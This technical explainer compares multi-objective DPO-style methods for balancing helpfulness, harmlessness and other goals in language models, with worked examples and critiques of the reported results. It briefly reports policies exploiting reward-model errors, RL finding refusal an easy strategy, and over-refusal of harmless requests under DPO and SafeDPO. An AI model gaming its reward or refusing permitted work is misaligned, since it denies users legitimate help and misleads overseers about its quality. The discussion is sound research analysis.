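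MODPO needs preference pairs for only one objective. The others can use any kind of reward, such as a score from a program that checks for errors. If no objective has preference pairs, a developer can take pairs of responses and label the preferred one at random. Random labels favour neither response, so the correction alone determines the margin.

### The MODPO experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on models based on LLaMA-7B. In the safety experiment, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a data set of responses to provocative prompts with separate human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a model at each helpfulness weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The harmlessness reward came from a language model trained with DPO on the harmlessness labels, which they also used as the policy for a helpfulness weight of 0.

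The first MODPO experiment replaced the human labels with labels from two existing reward models, which could then score the results exactly. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing to answer is an easy strategy to find through reinforcement learning. With β at 0.5, MODPO's advantage was larger, but its model drifted somewhat more from the reference model.

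MODPO also beat both DPO soups and loss weighting at each of the two values of β that Zhou and colleagues tried. They suggest that loss weighting suffers partly from learning two sets of noisy labels at once. It may also do worse because, as in the A and B example, it trains toward a different policy even when the labels are perfect. The comparisons with DPO soups and loss weighting used only the artificial labels. On the human labels, the researchers compared MODPO only with multi-objective RLHF, using GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness, and MODPO again had the better front.

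The second task was to write long answers to questions, using a given passage. Each experiment combined people's overall preferences with one narrower objective: relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO consistently beat multi-objective RLHF at similar distances from the reference model, and also did so with three objectives at once. But the same reward models guided the training and scored the answers, so the test could not show whether either method had exploited their mistakes. With a high weight on accuracy or completeness, the trained language models sometimes just copied sentences from the passage.

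MODPO requires less computation than multi-objective RLHF. One safety model took 4.0 GPU-hours to train with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF, and one question-answering model took 9.4 and 34.0. MODPO doesn't generate new responses during training, a step that takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning.

### Objections to MODPO

MODPO still needs a new policy for each set of weights, as Gupta and colleagues object. At 4 GPU-hours each, the figure for the safety models, the 66 policies for three objectives would take 264 GPU-hours. A soup would need only three policies, or about 12 GPU-hours, since a MODPO run takes about as much compute as a DPO run. MODPO suits a developer who wants one or a few particular balances better than one who wants to let every user choose.

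MODPO also brings back the reward models that DPO removed, and their errors affect the result. If the reward model puts A behind by 2 on harmlessness when the true gap is 1, the best margin falls from 0.5 to −0.2 and the policy favours the wrong response. Multi-objective RLHF would make the same mistake on this pair, and its policy could also exploit the reward model's errors on new responses.

Gupta and colleagues also cite experiments by Yang and colleagues as evidence of MODPO's "limited efficacy" in aligning different objectives, but the results were mixed. MODPO balanced helpfulness and harmlessness in an assistant, but failed to balance people's preferences with faithfulness to the original post when summarising Reddit posts. Yang and colleagues' own method did better on both tasks. Multi-objective RLHF and rewarded soups also struggled to improve faithfulness on the Reddit task. Yang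 and colleagues attribute this to the initial fine-tuning, which had made the model less faithful before either method began. MODPO's single failure, on a task where the main alternatives also struggled, is weak evidence of a general fault in the method.

The weights in the MODPO loss only multiply the reward differences, so the rewards themselves do not depend on them. Zhou and colleagues say that developers can train the reward models once for all weights or download existing ones, and their experiments reused one reward model across the whole range of weights. The policy does have to be trained again for each set. Chen and colleagues later wrote that MODPO requires separate reward models for different sets of weights, which is mistaken. They also list MODPO as a method that does not let the user specify weights, although the weights are part of its loss. Their experiments tested loss weighting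 but not MODPO itself.

### AMoPO

Adaptive multi-objective preference optimisation (AMoPO) does without both reward models and a reference model. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, build on SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token. They compute the loss once for each objective and add up the results:

−Σ w_k log σ( (s/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x_k) − (s/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x_k) )

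The prompt x_k is the user's prompt plus an instruction to focus on objective k, such as correctness, and a score for that objective. The preferred and dispreferred responses are the same for every objective. If the preferred response is more helpful but less correct, AMoPO still treats it as the better one when the instruction is to focus on correctness, so the loss never represents the conflict between the two objectives.

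The developer does not set the weights either. AMoPO calculates the average probability that the model gives to the tokens under each prompt, adds random variation, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. Objectives on which the model is more confident get slightly more weight. For example, average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 would give weights of 0.55 and 0.45 without the random variation.

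Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on data with scores for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% |
| SimPO | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| MODPO | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| AMoPO with equal, fixed weights | 57.6% | 63.6% |
| AMoPO with adaptive weights | 58.5% | 63.9% |

Fixed weights already produced most of the improvement over SimPO, so most of it probably came from the extra prompts. Adaptive weights helped more in a 32-billion-parameter model, where they raised the win rate from 65.3% to 69.3%. MODPO beat DPO by 11.3 points in the smaller model but trailed it by 0.7 in the larger.

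AlpacaEval 2 measures general quality, so a higher win rate does not show that a method handles trade-offs better. The three objectives also hardly conflicted in this experiment, since the gaps between preferred and dispreferred responses widened together for all three during training. Developers can replace the adaptive weights with their own, and Chen and colleagues did so on the Reddit summaries, where the objectives often conflict. With unequal weights, AMoPO behaved much like loss weighting, generally improving the objective with more weight and worsening the other.

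### Choosing pairs by their weaker score

It is also possible to leave the DPO loss alone and change which responses go into the pairs. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, generate eight replies at each turn of a conversation and have a language model score each reply on two objectives. They then rank the replies by the lower of their two scores. The top reply becomes the preferred response and the bottom one the dispreferred response. Here are three invented replies to someone in distress:

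| Reply | Practical help | Warmth | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The sum would rank reply 1 above reply 3, whereas MINT ranks reply 2 above reply 3. MINT's rule can also select balanced outcomes that no weighted sum ranks first, such as the imaginary model in the background section that scored five on both objectives.

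In the first experiment, Tu and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to give emotional support, starting from a version already fine-tuned for the task. On 406 turns from held-out conversations, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.72 for practical help and from 0.47 to 0.71 for warmth. The lower of the two scores on each turn rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64, and the average gap between them fell from 0.26 to 0.16. In the second experiment, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model played a seller negotiating a price and was scored on the quality of the deal and on warmth. The lower score rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

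These gains did not always last over whole conversations with a simulated partner. In the negotiations, MINT's lead on the lower score fell from 0.077 on the first turn to an average of 0.001 over eight turns. In emotional support, MINT stayed well ahead of the fine-tuned model it started from. But the Llama model without that fine-tuning averaged 0.315 on the lower score over full conversations, slightly above MINT's 0.292. Much of MINT's apparent gain may therefore have come from restoring balance lost during fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is.

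It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from ranking by the lower score. Training on the best of eight replies would probably raise both scores under many ranking rules, and Tu and colleagues did not repeat the procedure with replies ranked by the sum of the two scores. The model that chose the pairs also scored the final results, which favours any method trained on its choices.

MINT needs no objective weights, but the scale of the scores has the same effect. If the judge scored warmth more harshly, warmth would more often be the lower score, and training would favour it more. In the example, taking 0.3 off every warmth score would leave reply 1 with 0, reply 2 with 0.2 and reply 3 with 0.6. Reply 1 would then replace reply 3 as the dispreferred response.

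## Resolving conflicting gradients and setting minimum standards

Loss weighting adds up the gradients of several DPO losses, and the resulting step can improve one objective while making another worse. Some researchers correct the step when this happens. Others set a minimum level, or floor, for some objectives and determine the weights during training.

Suppose a network has only two parameters. The helpfulness loss falls fastest in the direction (3, −1), and the harmlessness loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Weighting the losses equally moves the parameters along the average of the two, (1, 0). For a small step, the gain on an objective is proportional to the dot product of the step with that objective's direction. This is 1 × 3 + 0 × (−1) = 3 for helpfulness, but 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1 for harmlessness. A step along (0.2, 0.4) would have improved both, with a dot product of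 0.2 for each.

Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, and here it is −4. A single conflicting pair is the extreme case, because its two labels produce gradients in exactly opposite directions and no step helps both objectives on that pair. Over a whole batch, the labels agree on some pairs, so the gradients usually oppose each other only in part, and a step that helps both objectives may exist.

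### How RACO corrects a step

Chen and colleagues, whose tests on Reddit summaries showed loss weighting trading one objective for another, propose a correction called RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives). It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a 2021 method for training one network on several tasks. Each update has five steps:

1. Compute one DPO loss per objective on a batch of pairs, and the direction v_i that lowers each loss fastest.
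2. Add up these directions using the user's objective weights: v₀ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …
3. Find the mix p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … that, when added to v₀ as a correction, does most for whichever objective is gaining least. The p_i are non-negative and sum to one.
4. Clip the mix by reducing any p_i that is larger than w_i to w_i.
5. Rescale the clipped mix to c times the length of v₀, add it to v₀, and update the parameters.

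The setting c lies between 0 and 1 and limits the size of the correction. In the two-parameter example with equal weights, the whole correction goes to harmlessness:

| Method | Step | Gain on helpfulness | Gain on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| RACO, c = 0.4 | (0.72, 0.28) | 1.87 | −0.43 |
| RACO, c = 0.8 | (0.43, 0.57) | 0.74 | 0.13 |

A RACO step can still harm an objective if the conflict is strong and c is small. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.4 for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, and to 0.7 or 0.8 for the others.

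CAGrad can give most of the correction to the objective that the user cares about least, and clipping is meant to limit this. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping caps each correction weight at the user's weight, which gives 0.3 and 0.2. Only their ratio matters after rescaling, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%, still twice the user's weight. In the table, the correction contains only one objective, so rescaling restores its length and clipping has no effect.

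Every RACO step is still a weighted sum of the same gradients, but RACO in effect recomputes the weights at each update. With c at 0.8, the step in the table has the same direction as a loss-weighting step with weights of about 0.32 and 0.68.

### Brevity against quality

DPO makes answers longer by accident, but developers can deliberately train for brevity. Chen and colleagues did this with their Reddit pairs, where brevity and quality often conflict. A program assigned the brevity labels by comparing lengths, so they cost almost nothing.

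The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, then used 2,000 held-out pairs to measure how strongly each model favoured the better summary and the shorter one. On Qwen with unequal weights, RACO improved both scores, while loss weighting and AMoPO generally did not. On Llama with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved brevity. Across five sets of weights, RACO produced the best set of trade-offs between quality and brevity on both models.

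Both scores can rise together only through pairs where the labels agree, so RACO seems to have learned more from pairs where the shorter summary was also the better one.

These scores measure which of two existing summaries a model favours, not the length of what it writes. A label that always marks the shorter summary as better sets no minimum length, so only the quality labels discourage summaries that are too short to be useful.

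In a second experiment, two judge models scored newly written summaries of 2,000 posts for quality and faithfulness to the original. RACO again had the better front, especially at very unequal weights. In a separate test on quality and brevity, clipping also made the most difference at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and less at equal weights.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In their safety experiments, Chen and colleagues used the BeaverTails pairs to train base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each with 4 billion parameters. They then had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's responses with those of loss weighting and AMoPO, and told it to put harmlessness first.

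RACO's win rate was above 50% in 18 of the 24 comparisons. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, its win rates ranged from 53% to 77%. The six win rates below 50% all came at weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and the lowest was 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that at high harmlessness weights, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, a trade this judge would mark down.

The percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each comparison used 83 or 166 prompts. With so few prompts, any result between about 42% and 58% could be due to chance. None of RACO's losses falls outside that range, but more than half of its wins do. The evidence therefore favours RACO, although several individual comparisons are inconclusive.

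### MGDA-Decoupled

Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) doesn't require objective weights to be set in advance. Its step is the shortest weighted average of the objectives' directions, which improves all the objectives whenever any step can improve them all. In the two-parameter example, the resulting weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, which produce the step (0.2, 0.4).

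MGDA gives more weight to objectives with short gradients. An objective that is almost solved has a very short gradient, so it can take nearly all the weight and stall training on the others. *MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) divides each gradient by its loss before calculating the weights, then applies those weights to the original gradients. This gives more weight to objectives with a large remaining loss.

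They illustrate this with a two-parameter problem in which both objectives have the same optimum. Their method reached it in 265 steps and equal weights reached it in 1,201, while ordinary MGDA stalled.

The change also removes MGDA's guarantee that a small step won't harm any objective. Suppose the helpfulness loss in the earlier example is 1 and the harmlessness loss is 0.5. The method then gives them weights of 0.47 and 0.53. The step becomes (0.88, 0.06), which reduces harmlessness by 0.82. DPO losses all start at 0.693, so a difference this large would arise only if training reduced one loss much faster than the other.

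Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using UltraFeedback scores for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the dataset's highest-scoring response to the same prompt. The net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by 2.3 percentage points for Gemma and 4.7 for Qwen.

Most of that gain did not depend on how the method combined gradients. The net win rate on each objective was only 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than with equal weights. The researchers see this consistent lead as a sign that the method gets closer to the Pareto front, but they tested for statistical significance only against the models before training. They also point out that the four objectives share the same responses and often agree, so there was little conflict for gradient correction to resolve.

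### Separate directions for separate objectives

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains for one objective at a time and restricts later updates so that they don't disturb earlier ones. After safety training, for example, it breaks down the change in each weight matrix into directions, ranked by how much each contributes to the change. It then removes any part of the helpfulness update that lies along the top-ranked directions. If safety training had moved only the first of two parameters, a helpfulness update of (3, −1) would become (0, −1).

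Protecting more directions leaves fewer for training on the next objective. OrthAlign therefore estimates how much the safety reward would change if new training used the remaining directions, and makes as many available as it can while keeping that change within a set tolerance. Lin and colleagues report average improvements over the best earlier methods of 20.23% with two objectives and 13.96% with three.

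They prove that a small enough update leaves the safety score unchanged if that score's gradient lies entirely within the protected directions. For larger updates, their theorem limits how much the score can rise, but the developer needs a limit on how far it can fall. Using separate directions also can't resolve a conflict over the response itself. If the only helpful answer to a request is unsafe, learning to give it makes the model less safe, whichever parameters change.

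### Do weighted sums miss good policies?

Vári-Kakas and colleagues argue that fixed weights cannot reach balanced solutions where the Pareto front curves inward. The hypothetical model in the background section that scored five on both objectives was one such solution. But if a policy can represent any probability distribution over responses, the front cannot curve inward.

Suppose one response to a prompt scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 and 9. The reference model produces each response half the time.

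| Policy | First response | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8.3 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| B | 10% | 2.7 | 8.3 | 0.37 |
| Equal mix of A and B | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The mix scores exactly halfway between A and B because average rewards are linear in the probabilities. Its divergence is lower than theirs because KL divergence is convex, so a mix never diverges more than the average of its parts. Some policy can therefore always reach the point halfway between any two policies, or a better one. By a standard theorem of convex geometry, every point on the front is then best for some set of weights.

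*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums of objectives can reach the whole Pareto front for language models, assuming that the policy can represent every distribution over responses and that training finds the best policy for each set of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar result for reinforcement learning, but shows that weighted sums can miss part of the front if the policy must always act the same way in the same situation. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds that weighted sums can also miss parts of the front with ordinary multi-task networks, and that choosing at random between two networks solves the problem.

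A language model chooses its responses at random, but it has too few parameters to represent every distribution. If loss weighting gives a poor balance, the cause must be the model's limits, the loss or the optimiser. Averages over responses do not measure whether each response is balanced, so a developer who wants balance within each response would have to build it into the reward.

RACO does not correct the error from averaging labels instead of rewards. In the earlier example of responses A and B, it would settle at the same margin as loss weighting, −0.07 instead of 0.5. Its correction is always shorter than v₀, so it cannot reverse the step, or stop it unless v₀ is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, RACO converges to critical points of the weighted loss that loss weighting minimises.

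Any advantage must therefore come from the path training takes. A large network can have many critical points, and RACO may reach a better one or make more progress before training ends. Chen and colleagues also prove that clipping can make training with two objectives faster than unclipped CAGrad, but they don't compare it with loss weighting in that proof.

Research on multi-task learning gives some reason to doubt that gradient correction is necessary. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights matched specialised optimisers across language and vision tasks. Small choices about training settings often mattered far more than the optimiser, and the paper warns that researchers had not tuned their baselines enough. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues,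 2022) got similar results by adding up the losses and using standard regularisation.

But good weights can be hard to find. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) took fixed weights from the runs of specialised optimisers, including CAGrad, and found that training with these weights could perform about as well as the optimisers but was sometimes much less stable. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) use gradient measurements to choose fixed weights without a compute-intensive search.

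None of these studies tested DPO on conflicting preferences. Chen and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to that case. They tested five sets of weights, so they didn't judge loss weighting by a single bad choice. But they also tuned c for different models, and loss weighting has no equivalent setting.

### Setting a floor

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can set a floor on the average score for one objective. Training then improves the other objective as far as possible while keeping that average above the floor. The usual method multiplies the reward for the objective with the floor by a number λ and adds it to the other reward. Training raises λ while the average score is below the floor and lowers it when the score is above.

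In the email example, supplying the address scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and declining scores −1 and 2. Suppose the reference model does each half the time, β is 1, and the developer wants an average harmlessness of at least 1. The policy must decline two-thirds of the time, which happens when λ is about 1.56. In this case, a weighted sum with weights of 0.39 and 0.61 would give the same policy if β were also reduced to 0.39, but setting a floor saves the developer from searching for those weights.

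The policy still supplies the address a third of the time, because the floor applies only to the average. If the developer required an average of 2.5, no policy could reach it, since even declining every time scores only 2. λ would keep rising until it reached whatever limit the developer had set.

### A threshold chosen in advance

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to DPO and IPO. "Primal-dual" means that training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. The DPO version first trains a policy on helpfulness labels and uses that policy's implicit rewards in place of a reward model. It then trains a second policy on harmlessness labels, correcting for helpfulness much as MODPO does.

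The IPO version, which does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, limits the chance that a response from the policy is judged more harmful than one from the reference model. Of two responses from the reference model, each is equally likely to be judged more harmful, so a limit of 50% requires the policy to be no worse than the reference model. A limit of 45% requires an improvement. If all the reference model's responses were equally harmful, no policy that chose among them could meet the 45% limit.

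The developer sets the limit, and the theory assumes that at least one policy does better than the limit requires. With enough data and training, the violation then becomes small, though not necessarily zero. If no policy can meet the limit, the guarantee does not apply and λ rises to its maximum.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models and scored them with existing reward models. Higher is better in every column. SafeDPO, an earlier method, uses labels marking each response as safe or unsafe.

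| Method | Llama, harmlessness | Llama, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Primal-dual DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Primal-dual DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Primal-dual IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

The IPO version beat SafeDPO on both scores with both models. Part of its lead may come from richer data, because it used repeated comparisons between newly sampled responses. These runs kept λ fixed, so they compare different weightings but do not test whether the method can enforce a minimum standard. On an older Alpaca model, a version that adjusted λ did better than the fixed settings with less than an hour of extra training.

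### A floor that moves

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOPO, a method that sets minimum standards without requiring the developer to know what level is achievable. MOPO maximises how often the policy's responses are preferred on a main objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. It checks a deliberately pessimistic estimate against each minimum to allow for errors in limited data.

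At regular intervals, MOPO resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. The floor is therefore likely to be achievable, but it can fall. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the policy starts with a 60% win rate on harmlessness. The next floor is 54%, and if the policy drops to that level, the one after is 48.6%. MOPO therefore limits how fast an objective can decline, but doesn't guarantee a fixed minimum. It also replaces the reference model at the same intervals, so the penalty doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point either.

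Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. When they trained it for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness together, MOPO scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, while MODPO scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08. Rewards-in-Context, the method by Yang, Pan and colleagues, scored slightly higher than MOPO on harmlessness (0.20) but lower on the other two. These scores are averages on normalised scales from three reward models. Because phi-1.5 is small, the results don't show how well MOPO works on larger models.

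### Safety labels as the standard

SafeDPO uses safety labels instead of a numerical floor. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) describe the method as taking ordinary preference pairs with a safety label for each response. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO reverses the preference. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. It also subtracts a set amount from the margin when only the dispreferred response is unsafe, so training separates such pairs further.

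Whoever labels the responses therefore sets the standard. A safe response always ranks above an unsafe one, no matter how helpful the unsafe one is, and helpfulness matters only when both responses are safe. When neither response meets the standard, the model learns nothing from the pair, even if one is much less dangerous than the other.

A safety standard does not protect helpfulness, since a model that refuses everything would meet it. Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned base models from eight families to follow instructions, then compared training methods on them. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. IPO mostly avoided these problems but improved safety only slightly.

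Their own method, Suan, sets no floor and instead limits how far training changes each response. Its loss is

−log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + τ ) + β Σ log cosh( ½ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) )

where the sum covers both responses in the pair. With τ at 1, the value they chose, a pair whose responses are equally likely gets a gradient weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 if τ were 0. The weight shrinks further as the preferred response pulls ahead. The second term is zero when a response has the same probability as under the reference model, and grows as it moves away in either direction.

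This second term discourages likelihood displacement. The two possible results of the worked pair have the same DPO loss and the same value for Suan's first term. But the second term, before multiplying by β, is 5.7 when both responses become less likely and 3.6 when the preferred one becomes more likely.

In the experiments, Suan came close to DPO on safety without the rise in refusals of harmless requests or the loss of quality. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the other methods. When they varied β for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama 3.1, Suan was consistently more helpful and refused fewer harmless requests.

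## One model that can be set to different trade-offs

Except for model merging, the methods described so far each produce a policy with one balance between objectives. Conditioning includes the desired balance in the model's input, so the same pair of responses can have opposite preference labels for different balances.

The DPO derivation still works, because the same prompt with two different settings simply counts as two prompts. If the setting is a list of objective weights w, the best policy is

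π*(y | x, w) = π_ref(y | x) exp((w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y))/β) / Z(x, w)

In the email example, supplying the address scored 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and declining scored −1 and 2. If β is 1 and the reference model does each half the time, this policy supplies the address 17% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.2, 62% at 0.5 and 93% at 0.8. The hard part is getting a real network to change its behaviour this much in response to a few extra tokens.

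### Requesting a level for each quality

Guo and colleagues' controllable preference optimisation (CPO) uses tags in the prompt to set the trade-off. Each tag, such as "Helpfulness: 5", requests a level from 1 to 5. A prompt can have tags for any combination of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Harmlessness has only two levels, 1 and 5, because the data mark each response as either harmful or harmless.

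Training begins with a supervised stage on 114,000 examples, about half of them ordinary conversations. In the rest, the tags before each response match the ratings it received, so the model learns from a mediocre answer what to write after "Helpfulness: 3".

The next stage is DPO on 120,000 pairs. Each prompt comes with four responses from different models, and CPO scores them according to the tags. Writing s for a response's rating on an objective and t for the requested level, that objective contributes

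−λ |s − t| if a tag requests a level, and s if no tag does

The total is a weighted sum of these contributions, which penalises a response for falling above or below a requested level and rewards high ratings on everything else. The response with the higher total is treated as preferred. Training then uses the DPO loss, with the tags added to the prompt and the model from the supervised stage as the reference model.

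Suppose supplying the email address is rated 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and declining is rated 2 and 5. If the tags are set to helpfulness 5 and harmlessness 1, supplying the address matches exactly and is the preferred response. If both tags are set to 5, supplying it is off by a total of 4 points and declining by 3, so declining is preferred.

When only one objective has a tag, the others still affect the score. With only "Helpfulness: 5" and λ at 0.5, the value in the main experiments, and leaving out the equal weights, declining to give the address scores 3.5 and supplying it scores 1, because harmlessness still counts in full.

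### Results for each tag

Guo and colleagues tested CPO on the same three benchmarks as ordinary DPO, with one tag at a time:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, "Helpfulness: 5" | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| CPO, "Honesty: 5" | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| CPO, "Harmlessness: 5" | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |
| CPO, best tag for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 |
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |
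| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 |

The headline result, in the fourth row, beats every other method trained on the same data, but no single setting achieves all three of its scores. To get them in practice, someone would have to recognise a jailbreak prompt in advance and switch to the harmlessness tag. CPO lets users choose a trade-off but does not remove it, since switching from the helpfulness tag to the harmlessness tag gains 3.93 points of harmlessness and loses 3.02 of helpfulness and 1.93 of honesty.

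CPO brings some improvement even without switching tags. With the honesty tag, the model scored higher than ordinary DPO on all three tests, though by only 0.13 points on harmlessness. Its average score matched that of Curry-DPO, which has no tags.

Combining several tags may give a better balance. When a user asked how to hide money from law enforcement, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies with the tags "Helpfulness: 5" and "Honesty: 5". When "Harmlessness: 5" was added, it warned that this was illegal and suggested lawful ways to protect wealth. This is only one example, and the benchmark table has no row for all three tags together.

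In separate runs on one objective at a time, Guo and colleagues also checked whether the model followed intermediate levels. These are the helpfulness scores:

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Supervised stage, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Supervised stage, then DPO with tags | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

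Ordinary DPO removed most of the control that the model had learned in the supervised stage, presumably because its labels mark the better response as preferred whatever level the tag requests. DPO with tags restored and extended that control. But at level 5 it scored only 0.09 higher than ordinary DPO, so nearly all of the added range consists of worse answers.

### Weights in the prompt and fresh responses

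CPO needs a rating on every objective for every response, which Gupta and colleagues consider laborious and probably expensive to collect. Their method, multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO), uses one reward model per objective instead. The reward models can come from separate data sets, because each can score any response. A training step works like this:

1. Draw objective weights at random and round them to one decimal place.
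2. Write the weights in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.3, Harmlessness: 0.7".
3. Sample two responses from the current policy.
4. Score both responses with each reward model, leaving the weights out of the prompt, and add up the scores using the weights.
5. Mark the response with the higher total as preferred, and make a DPO update with the weights in the prompt.

In the email example, supplying the address wins at any helpfulness weight above about 0.43, and declining wins below that.

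MO-ODPO applies the weights to rewards, which avoids the error that comes from averaging labels. For responses A and B in the earlier sections, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 correctly make A the preferred response, but the label still omits how much better A scores. If one response is better on both objectives, it is preferred at every weight, so the pair doesn't help the policy learn how its responses should change with the weights.

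Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. One benchmark measured the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on the Anthropic conversations. The other measured the trade-off between the quality of Reddit summaries and their faithfulness to the post, since the quality score favoured fuller summaries and the faithfulness score favoured shorter ones. The team evaluated each method at 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

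On both benchmarks and at both model sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning. The soups of online DPO models discussed earlier did better at the extremes and covered a wider range, so MO-ODPO did not dominate them. These soups and MO-ODPO used about the same total training, because each of the two models in a soup trained for one epoch on its own objective, while MO-ODPO trained for two epochs across all the objective weights.

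The reward models that guided training also produced these scores, so a policy could have scored higher by exploiting their mistakes. As a check, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A response won only if it was judged better on one objective and at least as good on the other in both presentation orders. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than the baselines', with the smallest lead over the prompt-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning.

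Training online gives the policy fresh feedback at each setting, but the developer has to generate two responses for each prompt and run every reward model on both. After one epoch on the summaries, different weights still gave fairly similar results, but the range of results widened with further training.

The choice of weights to train on also matters. On the Anthropic conversations, a model trained mostly on extreme weights could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summaries, a model trained mostly on balanced weights behaved much the same at every setting. Gupta and colleagues avoided both failures by tuning the distribution of weights for each task.

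### Conditioning on a fixed data set

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, condition the policy without generating new responses. At each training step they draw new weights, give them to the policy, and minimise

w₁ L₁(w) + w₂ L₂(w)

where L₁(w) and L₂(w) are the DPO losses for the two objectives when the policy receives w. This amounts to loss weighting for all weights at once, so it inherits the error from averaging labels. The weights do not appear as text. Small networks turn them into a mask, which rescales eight trainable vectors placed before the prompt.

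The researchers compared methods by hypervolume, which is the size of the region of scores that a set of results dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. A larger hypervolume is better, but the numbers depend on the scale and the reference point, so they are not comparable between studies. These are the results on a safety data set at 11 weight settings:

| Method | GPT-2, hypervolume | GPT-2, hours | Alpaca-7B, hypervolume | Alpaca-7B, hours |
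|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting, one model per setting | 0.1767 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| DPO soup | 0.1840 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

On Alpaca-7B, one conditioned model matched the hypervolume of 11 separate models in about a tenth of the time. Hypervolume was calculated here from losses on held-out pairs, so it measures how well each model fits the labels at each setting, not how good its own responses are.

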